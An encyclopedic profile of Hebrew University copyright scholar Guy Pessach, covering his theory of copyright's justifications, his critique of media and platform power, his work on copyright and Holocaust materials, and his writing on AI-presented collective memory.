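# Guy Pessach: copyright and media law scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem

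## Who is Guy Pessach, and what is his field?

Guy Pessach is an associate professor at the Faculty of Law of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He writes about copyright, media law and information policy. Readers are likely to discover his work through his articles on media power or his work with the legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry on collective memory, the shared picture of the past that a society keeps and passes on. In the articles on media power, he doubts that weaker copyright would free culture from large companies.

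He has also done more straightforward doctrinal work. Georgetown Law, where he has taught, lists his report on the balance of copyright in Israel, written for an international congress of comparative law and published in 2012. IUCC, the Israeli universities' computing centre, lists a 2019 introduction to Israeli intellectual property law that he co-wrote. He and Michael Birnhack edited *Authoring Rights* (2009), a collection on copyright law that one contributor includes in his publication list, Ono Academic College's *Yoav Mazeh* (2019).

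### Education and posts

Pessach earned both his law degrees, an LL.B. and a doctorate (LL.D.), at the Hebrew University. Before his academic career, he clerked for Justice Zamir at the Israeli Supreme Court, according to the university's *Guy Pessach*, the fullest of his official biographies. It dates from about 2017 and doesn't give the year of the clerkship.

Pessach was still a research student when the law review *Mishpatim* published his article *הבסיס העיוני להכרה בזכות יוצרים* (2001), or "The Theoretical Basis for Recognising Copyright", in the academic year 2000–01. The article, which won a prize, drew on material he had collected for his unfinished doctoral thesis, according to a note on its first page. He also thanked his supervisor, Professor Joshua Weisman, who had written a treatise on property law and published on authors' moral rights. The thesis therefore evidently dealt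 with copyright, and he cannot have finished it before that academic year. The university's profiles give neither its title nor the year of the degree.

He was a lecturer in the faculty by 2006 and an associate professor by about 2017. The promotion is hard to date more exactly because course syllabuses are poor evidence of a teacher's title. The Hebrew University's *דיני קניין רוחני, מידע וטכנולוגיה* (2014), a syllabus from December of that year, lists him as "Dr.", which would suggest he was promoted in the following two or three years. But the Hebrew University's *דיני קניין רוחני למוסמך* (2021), a syllabus for a master's course he coordinated, also lists him as "Dr.", years after he became an associate professor.

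The Hebrew University's English faculty profile, *Prof. Guy Pessach*, lists him as "On Leave" without a date. An older copy of the Hebrew profile, *פרופ' גיא פסח*, listed him as on sabbatical in 5779 (the 2018–19 academic year). The later copy omits the sabbatical, and the university's directory entry also gives his rank without mentioning leave. The English wording is most probably left over from the 2018–19 sabbatical, so the safest description is associate professor, with no current leave on record.

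Pessach was a Fulbright Scholar and a residential fellow at the Information Society Project, a research centre at Yale Law School. His biographies do not give the dates of his stay. He and Shur-Ofry presented a joint article in the Project's speaker series in 2018. A grant from the Israel Science Foundation supported their *Copyright and the Holocaust*, according to the paper's author note.

He has been a visiting professor at Columbia Law School, City University of Hong Kong, the University of British Columbia (UBC) and Georgetown's Center for Transnational Legal Studies. He was also an Erasmus Mundus visiting scholar at a University of Westminster centre for law, society and popular culture. Georgetown's list of these posts omits UBC, but it is the only list with dates. He taught courses at the Center on comparative copyright and on art, culture and law in autumn 2008, and returned in spring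 2017 to teach the theory of law and technology. The years of his other visits are uncertain.

### Exclusive rights, exemptions and fair use

Copyright is a set of exclusive legal rights over an original work, such as a novel, piece of music, painting, photograph, film or broadcast. Only the owner may copy the work or do the other acts that the statute reserves, or license someone else to do them. The owner is not always the author, since authors often sell or license their rights to a publisher or producer.

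Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the underlying idea or facts. It expires after a fixed term, when the work enters the public domain and anyone may use it.

Within those limits, the law also provides exemptions (also called exceptions or permitted uses), which are rules that allow a use of a protected work without the owner's consent. Many are narrow and specify the use they allow. Fair use, found in US and Israeli law, is open-ended. A court judges the particular use by weighing several factors, including its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market. Because of this flexibility, a user may not know whether the use was lawful until a court rules.

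Pessach's *Mishpatim* article discusses a 1966 American case that illustrates his field. The tycoon Howard Hughes wanted to stop a critical biography that was going to include passages from a series of older magazine pieces about him. He acquired the copyright in those pieces and sued for infringement. He lost, mainly because of fair use and because copyright does not protect facts.

### The utilitarian justification

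Pessach's article discusses the three usual justifications for granting such rights, not the law in force. He does not try to say how far copyright should reach, but he holds that its reach should depend first of all on the reasons for having it. This matters more for copyright than for land or cars because a work has no physical boundary, so the reasons for protecting it also help determine what is protected.

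The utilitarian case for copyright starts with the fact that a text or a song is a public good, because it is hard to keep people from using it and one person's use takes nothing away from another's. It is also far cheaper to copy than to create, so a rival who bears only the cost of copying can undercut whoever paid for the original. Everyone then has a reason to wait for someone else to invest, and society gets fewer works than it would value. Copyright addresses this by giving creators control over their work, and much of its economic value, for a limited period. On this view, the author is a means to public welfare, and the law should recognise copyright only where society as a whole gains from it.

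Pessach finds the other ways to pay for culture inadequate. Some people write for prestige or self-fulfilment, but publishers and film producers mostly do not invest for those reasons. State subsidy makes creators dependent on government, and officials seldom know where money would do most good. In 1970 Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, pointed to the head start that a first publisher enjoys. Pessach replies that technology has made copying faster and cheaper, so the head start is now worth less. Contracts with buyers offer little protection once a work is in circulation. Relying on a head start or contracts also rewards holding a work back until it can earn the most.

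He adds a second utilitarian argument, about markets, to the incentive argument. Whoever holds a physical object has some natural exclusivity over it, but works lack this and become tradable only through a property right. Trade then puts a price on works and steers investment towards those that people value. This argument favours a clear, general right with few exceptions, and it can support copyright even where no particular author needed the incentive.

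Copyright also has a social cost. It makes works more expensive to read or hear, and it makes new works more expensive to produce because authors build on earlier ones. Past some point, more protection leads to fewer works. Pessach takes this seriously but rejects the stronger claim that copyright is an economic monopoly, arguing that most works have substitutes. He also rejects the proposal to limit the right so that it covers only the cost of a work plus a reasonable profit. In parts of the book trade, most titles lose money and a few bestsellers cover the losses. If returns on bestsellers are capped, publishers will back only books that are sure to sell.

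He sees three limits to the utilitarian case. First, markets fail because they miss benefits that spread beyond buyer and seller, transaction costs block deals, and concentration or abuse of property rights harms competition. Second, nobody can find the point where the gain from incentives equals the harm from restricted access, so lawmakers can use the theory to decide what to weigh, but not to set the exact scope of protection. Third, welfare is only one value, and lawmakers who care about individual autonomy, democracy and distributive justice have to consider them separately.

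### The labour justification

Others start from the author's own claim. The philosopher John Locke argued that people own their bodies and their labour, and therefore what they make from unowned resources, provided they waste nothing and leave enough for others. Locke did not apply this to intellectual works, but later scholars and courts did. The condition of leaving enough for others is the useful one for copyright, because it suggests keeping a common stock of ideas and materials from which everyone has an equal right to create. Pessach likes this principle but finds it as vague in practice as the utilitarian balance.

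The step from owning one's body to owning one's product is also shaky. Pessach thinks the theory works better with an added argument from desert, which holds that labour takes effort and adds value, so the worker deserves a return in proportion to the value added. An obvious objection is that creative works are in large part social products, and their market price reflects demand and much else that the author did not supply, so it is unclear why the author should collect the full price.

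He answers that the copyright owner has usually bought the other contributions at market prices, and bears the loss if the work sells for less than those contributions cost. Anything the author took for free should stay free for others to use. Someone who translates a novel whose copyright has expired deserves rights in the translation but not in the plot, so a choreographer who has read only the translation may still turn the story into a ballet. This answer is fair, but only if one accepts market prices as the measure of what work deserves, an assumption Pessach states without defending it.

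Pessach himself raises a harder difficulty. The right is supposed to match the value the author added, as set by the market. But what the market will pay for a copyright depends on how broad the copyright is, so the argument is circular. To avoid this, he turns to the author's expectation of profit, judged by what creators in general may reasonably expect rather than what a particular author hoped for. This only partly works. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had objected that people's expectations themselves come from property law, and Pessach responds that law and expectation shape each other. He also admits that almost any use of a work could count as part of its potential market. He tentatively proposes starting with a broad right and exempting uses that do not harm a legitimate expectation, so the scope of the right depends largely on the exemptions.

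Deserving payment would not by itself entitle authors to control, since the law could let anyone use a work and pay afterwards. Pessach argues that exclusive control is the more reliable way to get authors their money, because otherwise they would have to find and sue users, courts are bad at pricing works, and some users would never pay. He concludes that this control has no more weight than the financial interest it serves.

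### The personality justification

The third answer concerns the author's personal freedom and has little to do with money. Kant and Fichte saw a literary work as an expression of its author's self, so they held that using it without permission infringed the author's freedom. Hegel had a broader account of property, in which it lets people realise themselves by exercising their will on things in the world. Modern writers often treat Hegel as a founder of this theory of copyright, but Pessach points out that Hegel's own remarks on copyright are mostly about incentive and reward.

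He applies the theory narrowly. It fits a poem but not a telephone directory, a database or a circuit diagram, however much effort went into making them. It also doesn't justify rights for a publisher or producer, who has no such bond with the work. It supports the author's moral rights to be named on the work, to prevent its distortion, and to decide whether to publish it. It cannot justify the economic rights, which make up most of copyright in practice.

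Pessach worries that the personality justification is used to support economic rights as well. He sees its influence in the rule that a work must be original, which in many countries governs both economic and moral rights. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that originality requires some creativity, and the Israeli Supreme Court took a similar position. Pessach thinks this is at least partly a mistake from a utilitarian standpoint, because a compilation with no creativity can be valuable to society and still need an incentive. The personality justification can also lead to too much protection, when a company's financial interest is treated as a personal right and the company gets more control than it needs.

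Apart from moral rights, Pessach ends the article by treating copyright as a protection for financial interests, justified by fairness to those who invest and by the public benefit of having works made and distributed. This view of property is fairly generous, since it covers publishers and producers as well as authors, and works with no creative spark. It also has a definite limit, which he illustrates with the Hughes case. Two of the three judges in that case gave as a further reason for refusing an injunction that Hughes was trying to suppress a book because of its content, not to protect the income from some old magazine articles. Pessach agrees, and calls such a use of copyright a kind of private censorship. He sees no reason for the law to enforce exclusive control that serves neither the owner's financial interest nor the public purposes of copyright.

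## What does he argue about copyright, free content and media power?

In his *Mishpatim* article Pessach asked what justifies copyright. From 2003 he wrote more about how copyright affects media markets. He argues that broad copyright helps studios, labels and publishers crowd out other culture, so it needs limits. But very weak copyright lets large internet platforms gather the audience instead, and Pessach thinks they can be just as bad for diversity and authors' incomes.

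### How broad copyright narrows culture

In *Copyright Law as a Silencing Restriction on Noninfringing Materials* (2003), Pessach argued that copyright, through its effect on the market, can deprive even works that copy nobody of their audience. He called this loss one of copyright's "diversity externalities", meaning harms to the range of culture that affect people outside the deal. Critics of copyright often worry instead about the works it forbids, such as an unlicensed sequel.

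Broad rights cover adaptations and spin-offs as well as copies, so they are worth most to companies whose works can sell in many markets at once, and these companies invest in such works. They also control the main distribution channels, where they favour their own content. Audiences reinforce this pattern. Pessach (2013), citing the earlier article, explains in *Deconstructing Disintermediation* that films and songs are partly "solidarity goods", which people value more because others enjoy them too. A heavily promoted film therefore draws viewers away from independent films because so many others have seen it. Pessach (2016) argues in *Beyond IP* that where large media companies dominate, extensive copyright supports mass-market products and restricts other kinds of creative activity.

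Copyright owners who did not control cinemas, broadcasters or shops could not push other works aside so easily, and Pessach's later change of emphasis depends on this point. He had also used a version of the argument that broad copyright lets publishers use bestsellers to pay for riskier books, in *Mishpatim*. By 2003 he had joined the critics of that argument, who replied that media companies mostly spread their risk across several likely hits.

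### Exemptions with something owed in return

One remedy is to widen copyright exemptions, and *Reciprocal Share-Alike Exemptions in Copyright Law* (2008) would attach a condition to them. In open licensing, "share-alike" means anyone who builds on a work must let others use the result on the same terms. Pessach's title applies this idea to exemptions, so that anyone who relies on one to use other people's works would owe others a similar freedom.

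In an invented example, a broadcaster uses a short clip from an independent documentary in a review programme, under an exemption, without asking or paying. In return, it would have to let the documentary maker use a comparable clip from its own programmes, and could not prevent this through contract terms or copy protection. Fair use might already cover the second clip in principle, but the condition would matter where a company benefits from an exemption and uses contracts or technical locks to deny it to everyone else. Pessach later cited the 2008 article on this problem, giving YouTube as an example of a platform that benefits from limited liability while imposing restrictive terms on its users.

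He returned to the subject in *Toward a New Jurisprudence of Copyright Exemptions* (2015). He had earlier written about *The New Israeli Copyright Act* (2010), in a paper subtitled a case study in "reverse comparative law". The 2007 Act replaced a British statute of 1911. According to Elkin-Koren and Netanel (2020), in *Transplanting Fair Use Across the Globe*, its fair use section closely translates the American one, except that its list of purposes sets some outer limit on what can qualify, while the American list only gives examples. US copyright industries objected that the section would severely undermine owners' rights. Pessach, by contrast, recommended a robust fair use exemption in 2013 as a better way to support open culture than removing intermediaries.

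### The free-culture case

Free culture, the position that much weaker copyright would make culture more open, diverse and democratic, starts from the same complaint as Pessach's 2003 article. Its supporters add that publishers and labels needed strong rights when they had to pay for presses, warehouses and shops, but digital distribution needs very little capital. The copyright scholar Jessica Litman, who made what Pessach in 2013 called the most recent compelling argument for the reform, makes this argument too, and adds that authors keep writing even though they receive only a modest share of what copyright earns. On this view, most of the money buys no extra authorship, so the law could cut distributors' rights sharply without losing many works.

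Yochai Benkler's work on collaboration provides evidence that people will also produce a great deal without payment, as they do on Wikipedia. Lawrence Lessig stresses how much people can create by reworking existing culture once the law lets them. The "long tail" theory holds that online search and unlimited shelf space let niche works reach buyers that no shop could have served. If all this is right, removing publishers, labels and other intermediaries between creators and audiences, known as disintermediation, should help both. The reformers would legalise some file-sharing, protect internet services from liability for what their users post, and make it easier for authors to take back rights they have signed away.

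In *The Cost of Free and Paradoxes of Informational Capitalism*, a blog post for a Yale conference, Pessach (2015) wrote that both the criticism of intellectual property and the search for alternatives rest on "concrete and persuasive arguments". He shares the reformers' aims of strengthening authors and making cultural production more dispersed, but doubts that their methods will achieve them.

### What happens when the middleman goes

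Pessach argues that people faced with far more material than they can look at need someone to sort it, so intermediaries would survive even without copyright. The new intermediaries are search engines, social networks and video sites. They tend to become very large because most of their costs are fixed, and each extra user adds little cost while making the service more attractive to others. Users also find switching a nuisance. Pessach applies the solidarity effect from his 2003 article to the platforms themselves, arguing that people go where their friends and their culture already are.

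The legal part of Pessach's argument concerns a "safe harbour" in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which shields a hosting service from liability for infringing material that its users upload. To qualify, the service must remove material when an owner notifies it, act if it already knows of the infringement, and not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court confirmed that video-sharing platforms can use the safe harbour and that only knowledge of specific infringing items obliges them to act.

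Pessach argues that this rule, more than anything else, made YouTube dominant. The site could carry whole catalogues of popular music and video without getting permission first, and removing items later did little to slow its growth. Competitors that licensed their content in advance had costs that YouTube avoided. Once YouTube had the audience, it offered to share revenue with rights owners, who by then had to accept its terms or go unseen.

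Those terms were poor, in his account. YouTube's partner programme paid creators only a share of advertising revenue, at rates it did not disclose, and it offered no advances or individual negotiation. Advertising also affects what people make, because each creator on a platform is under pressure to deliver large audiences to advertisers. Broadcasters in the older media faced the same pressure, but they could spread the risk over many programmes, which individual creators usually cannot do.

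Pessach also uses the example of AOL, which bought the *Huffington Post* for more than $300 million. None of the roughly 15,000 bloggers who had helped to build it received anything, and some of them brought a claim, which a court dismissed. His other example is Instagram, which in December 2012 announced terms that seemed to let it sell the use of members' photographs to advertisers, then withdrew the language after a day of protest. Pessach takes the retreat as a sign that platforms can go too far, but points out that members still had no say in the remaining terms. The bloggers' case is the weaker example, since many of them wrote for exposure and had agreed to do so unpaid.

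### The YouTube estimate

Pessach tries to measure the problem only once, with a rough calculation of the share of YouTube's revenue that goes to rights owners. YouTube reported that videos in its revenue programme received about three billion views a week. People in the music industry told him that rights owners received around one dollar per thousand views, and outside estimates put the company's yearly revenue at about $3.5 billion. At one dollar per thousand views, rights owners would receive $3 million a week and, by his arithmetic, $144 million a year, or about 4 per cent of revenue. He puts the share at no more than 5 per cent, which he thinks is very low for a company that did not finance the content.

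The figure is not very reliable. Pessach acknowledged that payment data were hard to get and cited reports of rates below his own. But the same inputs imply that YouTube took in more than $22 for every thousand of these views and passed on $1. Creators may really have been paid that little, but the revenue estimate may also have included advertising elsewhere on the site, or his informal payment rate may have been too low.

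His comparison with older media is even looser. He points to advances, production budgets and union agreements in film and television, which all matter, but he gives no equivalent percentage for a record label or publisher. He also cites research by Martin Kretschmer in which the top tenth of composers and songwriters earned 80 per cent of that group's income, so steep inequality among creators is not peculiar to platforms.

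The safe harbour also does not explain why YouTube beat its rivals, because it protected them too. Two of the rulings Pessach cites concerned Veoh, another video site, which won its cases on the safe harbour but still failed as a business. The rule may have been necessary for a site like YouTube to grow as it did, but network effects better explain why one site won, and they would still operate under stricter copyright.

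### Old media as a counterweight

The companies that Pessach criticised in 2003 look more useful if platforms are the new concentration of power. As he wrote in the lecture abstract *Disintermediation in Copyright Law*, "yesterday's foes may become today's friends". A record company with a large catalogue can bargain with YouTube, while a singer cannot. Publishers and studios also pay for work in advance and have long experience of backing risky projects. Pessach draws here on the media scholar C. Edwin Baker, who wanted a mixture of commercial and public media institutions so that each could make up for the others' faults.

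He proposes narrowing the safe harbour for commercial platforms. Courts could treat advertising income as a financial benefit from infringement, which would leave the protection mainly to individuals and non-commercial services. He would keep broad protection for technologies that people run themselves, including file-sharing software with substantial lawful uses, because no single company controls their audience. He wants ownership rules that protect authors against publishers and producers but still let those companies assemble large catalogues to bargain with. He therefore resists the reformers' plan to leave more rights with individual authors, because he thinks authors could do little with those rights against a dominant platform.

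Pessach answers several objections in the article. Some people value YouTube as an archive, a role relevant to his work on memory. He replies that preserving old material is different from paying for new work, and that non-profit bodies can also preserve it. Others distrust the old media companies, but he argues that the companies' past conduct matters less than their changed position, since platforms now limit their power.

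Pessach also considers the alternative of compulsory licences, under which the law lets anyone use a work for a set fee and authors get paid without needing a studio or label behind them. He accepts that this would improve authors' incomes, but argues that it would also guarantee platforms a supply of content that no owner could withhold, which might strengthen them further. It also wouldn't pay for a film before it is made. In the *Mishpatim* article, he defended exclusive control mainly as a reliable way to get authors paid. Here he also defends it as a means of bargaining over power.

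He says less about how a narrower safe harbour would affect new platforms. Google could afford lawyers, licences and filtering systems that a small competitor might not, so a reform meant to restrain Google could end up protecting it from competitors. His exception for non-commercial services does not help new commercial platforms.

### The price of free content

In 2016, Pessach extended the argument from YouTube to the whole economy of free content. He argued that a company that sells advertising and personal data needs songs and articles to be free because that draws people in. Firms that charge for their work then have to compete with a price of zero. Investment moves from making content to building services that attract traffic and collect information. The platform also keeps the data about who watched what, so creators may know little about their audience.

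Pessach argues that several rules in American law, each with good reasons behind it, together gave profit-seeking companies a large supply of material they did not have to license. He lists the safe harbour, fair use rulings in favour of search engines and Google's book-scanning project, limits on liability for other people's infringements, and a narrow reading of the right to distribute works online.

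As evidence of concentration, Pessach reports that Google had about 70 per cent of search, YouTube about 70 per cent of online video and Facebook more than half of social networking traffic. These shares, from a book published in 2012, establish that a few companies controlled distribution, but not that content had become less varied. One dominant video site may carry a wider range of work than a dozen television channels did, and Pessach credits amateur and collaborative production with adding to diversity. He argues plausibly that advertising pulls creators towards similar, popular material, but he offers no measurements of this effect.

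*Some Realism about Copyright Skepticism* (2017), in the Hebrew University's list of his publications, covers many of the same issues and extends the analysis to privacy law. If companies choose content partly for the personal data it yields, limits on collecting data will change what they support. Privacy law then regulates the media as well as protecting individuals. It probably suits the problem he describes better than copyright does, because it directly affects the source of revenue, whereas a platform with all the copyright licences it needs could still make money from its users' data.

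In a faculty interview (Herman, *Researchers in the Field*), Pessach accuses Google and Facebook of inflating the free-culture argument in a "manipulative" way to gain power that may exceed that of the old media barons. The court cases in his articles show that Google and other companies benefited from exemptions and limited liability, but they do not show manipulation. Evidence of lobbying or of funding for advocates would better support that charge.

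In the same interview he says that an examination of YouTube and similar bodies, "including an empirical study", found that concentration, lack of diversity and unequal distribution are liable to increase in a free-culture environment. He gives no sample, method or figures for the study. The closest match in his published articles is the 2013 calculation, but it concerns payments to creators and could not support a finding about diversity.

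### Replies, and whether the two halves fit

Commentators quickly used the 2013 article in an older dispute. Copyhype (2013), a blog by Terry Hart of the industry-backed Copyright Alliance, summarised it sympathetically. Techdirt's *Hollywood's New Talking Point* (2013) responded to that summary by saying the article defended gatekeepers, who in Techdirt's view hold creators back and hand "a winning lottery ticket" to very few of them. It also pointed out that Pessach had written an essay and not a study. That second point is a fair comment on the evidence, but the charge of defending gatekeepers is less fair, because Pessach had spent years criticising them and wanted copyright to protect authors against them. Pessach told Herman that both extremes had attacked or supported his findings to suit their own interests, and had ignored the distinctions he drew.

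Pessach answers the suspicion that he changed sides by calling copyright's regulatory role "Janus-faced". He argues that the law should limit protection where owners would use it to enclose culture, and use protection to restrain platforms where free use of works would concentrate power. In 2016 he admitted to "a contradiction" between the way intellectual property strengthens large media companies and the way it might counterbalance platforms. The two positions are logically consistent, because both oppose concentrated control over distribution, and a rule that disperses power in one market can concentrate it in another.

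Pessach's arguments are less consistent in their details. In 2013 he recommends robust fair use, but in 2016 he counts broad fair use among the rules that helped the platforms grow. He needs some way to favour the ordinary user over the company that copies millions of books. The reciprocal condition he proposed in 2008 would be a natural candidate, since a platform that relied on an exemption would have to open its own material in return, but he does not develop it for this purpose in either the 2013 or the 2016 article.

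A second tension concerns authors. In the interview, Pessach says that moderate but still significant copyright should make the media environment more competitive, decentralised and diverse, particularly if it concentrates on "the creative layer". The 2013 article would let producers and publishers gather rights from that same layer, on the theory that they bargain better. These positions are compatible if authors keep enough protection against the companies that represent them, but Pessach doesn't specify what that protection would involve or how much copyright counts as moderate.

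The claim that moderate copyright produces more diverse media therefore remains reasonable but untested. Pessach comes close to testing it when he compares American law with Canadian law, where he finds no similar judicial support for platforms built on free content. But he compares only the rulings and does not examine whether Canadian media were more diverse. This would be hard to test because Canadians use the same YouTube as people in other countries.

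## How does he think law and AI shape collective memory?

In his work on collective memory, Pessach extends his interest in media power to the question of who decides what later generations will be able to see of the past. Copyright owners have some of that power because they can refuse permission to copy old material. Museums and technology companies gain more of it when they use AI to present the past.

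### From public archives to private platforms

Pessach (2008), in *[Networked] Memory Institutions*, argued that the digital age was bringing more private control of memory institutions, the bodies that preserve and present the past. In his interview with Herman, he said that a few physical archives, such as national libraries and state archives, used to have great power over what survived. Individuals and communities can now record and upload their own material, and he expects people who study our time to rely on it. He therefore counts YouTube as a memory institution, even though it is also a place for present-day debate.

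He calls his conclusions "ambivalent". Wider participation makes the record of the past more democratic, but private ownership raises concerns that he does not specify in the interview. One possible concern is that a video site keeps material only as long as that suits its business, whereas a state archive exists to preserve it. His 2013 suggestion that non-profit bodies could preserve the record instead is weaker if much of it exists only on the platform.

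Copyright also makes preservation harder for non-profit bodies. A library can keep a letter or a reel of film on its shelves without asking anyone, but preserving it digitally means copying it, which can require the rights owner's permission. Pessach told Herman that rights owners could therefore control cultural preservation. He wanted reforms that would respect creators' rights but keep digital memory diverse and democratic.

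American copyright law has an exemption for preservation by libraries and archives, but as Pessach and Shur-Ofry point out, it does not let them offer digital copies to the public outside their premises, and it does not mention museums. Fair use helps only partly. In the Google Books case, the court allowed Google to scan whole library collections, but on the basis that the public would see only extracts from works in copyright. Where neither exception applies, an institution that wants to put a complete collection online must find the copyright owner of each item. This is impossible for many "orphan works", whose owners are unknown or cannot be reached.

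### Works that victims hid

In *Copyright and the Holocaust* (2018), Pessach and Shur-Ofry ask how copyright affects the memory of the Holocaust, and whether ordinary copyright rules suit the works that victims and perpetrators left behind. Access to original material is unusually important for this subject. Historians write of a "problem of representation", meaning that killing on this scale is so hard to grasp that ordinary storytelling conveys little of it. Letters, diaries, photographs and films from the time help convey it, and many were still in copyright when the article appeared.

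Many victims hid their work so that others would one day find it. In the Warsaw ghetto, a group led by Emanuel Ringelblum compiled the Oyneg Shabes archive, thousands of documents on Jewish life under Nazi occupation, and buried it in metal boxes and milk cans. Searchers found two of its three parts after the war, but never the third. Members of the Jewish police in the Kovno ghetto secretly wrote a history of their force for a "future historian", and building workers found it in 1964. In the Theresienstadt camp, Viktor Ullmann and Peter Kien wrote *Der Kaiser von Atlantis*, an opera satirising Hitler. Ullmann gave the manuscript to a fellow prisoner before the Nazis sent him to Auschwitz and murdered him. The opera was not performed until 1975.

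The usual reasons for copyright hardly apply to these works, because their authors did not write for money and wanted an audience more than control. This fits the limit on exclusive control that Pessach set in *Mishpatim*.

Several rules nevertheless hinder publication. American courts have tended to treat a work's unpublished status as a reason against fair use, out of respect for the author's decision to withhold it. Ghetto authors did not have that choice, because they could be killed for trying to publish. Courts are also more likely to find fair use when a use transforms a work or takes only part of it, but a memorial museum usually wants to show the whole document unaltered. An unpublished work by an unknown author stays in copyright in the US for 120 years from its creation, so some of these works will remain protected until the 2060s.

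The extent of this harm is less certain. Pessach and Shur-Ofry cite a study by Barton Beebe in which courts counted a work's unpublished status against fair use in 29 of 37 decisions, but also one by Matthew Sag that found no significant effect. Their best evidence of lost access is testimony to Congress in 2008, in which a representative of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum said the museum could not responsibly take even a minimal risk of infringement. The works it might hold back included a young woman's diary from a Polish ghetto and music composed in the camps. This is direct evidence of caution at a major institution, but it does not establish how much the public has missed.

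### Works that the perpetrators left

Courts have treated Nazi works as ordinary property. In 1939 an American appeals court upheld the copyright in *Mein Kampf* and stopped a publisher from selling an unauthorised full text. In France, Hitler's publishers sued over an unabridged edition and had it destroyed, which left French readers with an authorised translation that omitted the anti-French passages.

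Leni Riefenstahl, who directed the propaganda film *Triumph of the Will*, demanded that the makers of a 1960 documentary remove her footage or obtain the rights. Germany's federal court decided in 1969 that the copyright belonged to the Nazi Party and that the state should administer it, but she continued to be paid. In 2015 a Munich court upheld the copyright in Joseph Goebbels' diaries in a dispute over extracts in a scholarly book.

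Pessach and Shur-Ofry argue that such decisions make propaganda look like normal authorship and let the perpetrators and their successors influence how others tell the story. The French case best supports the claim about influence, because the lawsuit kept readers from seeing passages that might have warned them. A demand for royalties makes a book or film more expensive but doesn't necessarily change its content.

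### What courts could change

Pessach and Shur-Ofry would keep copyright in Holocaust materials, but they want courts to reinterpret existing rules without waiting for a new statute. For works by victims who died, or whose identity or fate is unknown, courts could find an implied licence, meaning permission that a judge infers from the circumstances. An American court found such a licence in 2006 where the owner knew of a use and encouraged it, even passively. Pessach and Shur-Ofry admit that they are asking courts to go further, because murdered authors could not have known of later uses.

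The licence would cover only what the author would presumably have wanted. Before a London performance of *Der Kaiser von Atlantis*, a medium claimed that the dead Ullmann had dictated musical revisions to her. Under the proposed rule, the company could perform the opera but not change it. This reasoning works well for the Warsaw archive and the Kovno history, whose authors wrote that they wanted readers. It is weaker for private letters and diaries, because people may hide a diary to save it without wanting strangers to read it.

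For Nazi works, Pessach and Shur-Ofry propose the defence of copyright misuse, which stops owners from enforcing a copyright in ways that go against the public policy behind it. Demanding royalties for clips of *Triumph of the Will* in a film about the Nazi regime would be misuse, and so would the pre-war lawsuits over *Mein Kampf*. But they would not necessarily object to what Bavaria did after the war, when it acquired the rights to the book and used them to stop its circulation.

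That exception is hard to reconcile with Pessach's criticism of Howard Hughes for private censorship. Bavaria had a far better motive, but it too used copyright to suppress content rather than to protect income. The exception also seems to conflict with the article's argument that people need the full text to understand Nazi ideology.

In 2018 the two scholars deferred the wider question of whether copyright should remain neutral about a work's content, citing an unpublished manuscript of their own. Shur-Ofry and Lion (2022) have since traced the copyright in *Mein Kampf* through several countries in *Copyright Neutrality?*, an article Pessach did not co-write. They found that the copyright played a surprisingly central role in spreading Nazi ideology, and they call for changes to copyright doctrine.

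The 2018 article also proposes changes to fair use. Judges would count a work's connection with the Holocaust in the user's favour, disregard a victim's failure to publish, and accept the copying of a whole work, unaltered, in suitable cases. Like the other proposals, these depend on how a judge views the facts of each case. But the museum held works back because it would not risk a lawsuit, even where the risk was small. A flexible defence does little to reassure such an institution until somebody else has won with it, so a clear statutory exemption would probably lead to the release of more material. Pessach and Shur-Ofry accept that their measures would not fully solve the orphan works problem.

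### A recorded witness who takes questions

Shur-Ofry and Pessach's 2020 article, *Robotic Collective Memory*, shifts the focus from access to old material to the machines that present it. It is Pessach's most substantial known work on AI. The article's main example is New Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, which holds more than 55,000 video testimonies of the Holocaust and other atrocities.

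For this project, a survivor sits beneath a half-dome of lights and more than 100 cameras and answers as many as 2,000 questions. Visitors can later ask the survivor's image their own questions. Software compares the words of each question with the stored answers and plays the most relevant recording unchanged. In a classroom demonstration, the image of Holocaust survivor Pinchas Gutter tells one pupil how old he was when the war ended. When another asks about songs from his youth, he sings a Polish lullaby he learned from his mother.

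Shur-Ofry and Pessach call this "robotic memory", although it involves no physical robot. They use "robotic" for any AI agent that interacts with people in a human-like way, because people respond to such agents much as they do to robots with bodies.

The project will become more valuable as the last survivors die and can no longer visit schools. Testimony lets people see the life of one person instead of an abstract number of victims. Conversation may strengthen this effect because the witness appears to look at the visitor and reply. The article draws on research showing that people attribute human qualities to social robots even when they know how the machines work. It is reasonable to expect the same here, but the evidence about the project is mainly observers' impressions. The researcher Noah Shenker found the encounters moving, while another researcher, Dan Leopard, noticed interruptions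 and something uncanny.

Every archive involves choices, but the lifelike format makes visitors less likely to notice them. A person seems simply to be replying, although somebody chose the witnesses, wrote the questions and trained the software that selects the answers. The format also changes the testimony. Shenker observed that Gutter no longer tells his story from start to finish, because visitors' questions determine what they hear. Something important may never come up if nobody asks about it.

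Shur-Ofry and Pessach also worry about tampering. When a reporter told the virtual Gutter that the gas chambers had not existed, its recorded reply was that deniers are as bad as the perpetrators. A hacker could make it give a very different answer. People can also forge documents, but a false statement from a trusted witness may do more damage.

### Memory fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally and carefully for a person who depends on them, as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin applied the idea to companies that collect personal data and called them "information fiduciaries". These companies encourage people to trust them, and they know far more about their users than users know about them. Balkin therefore argues that they owe duties to users even when no contract creates any.

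Shur-Ofry and Pessach see a similar relationship when an institution uses AI to present the past, and they call such an institution a memory fiduciary. Visitors trust a museum to show them genuine testimony, and they cannot realistically inspect its archive or software. A memory fiduciary has duties both to people like Gutter, who entrust it with their memories, and to its audience, whereas Balkin's duties protect only the people whose data a company holds. The term covers private companies as well as public bodies, so Google could be a memory fiduciary when it presents online exhibitions with museums.

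The article gives two further reasons for these duties. The first is that collective memory is vulnerable to manipulation because it is a public good. This inference is weak, because the usual public-goods argument, which Pessach used in *Mishpatim*, explains why markets supply too little of something, not why people distort it. The second reason is better: shared memory helps form people's identities, which gives them a claim to take part in shaping it.

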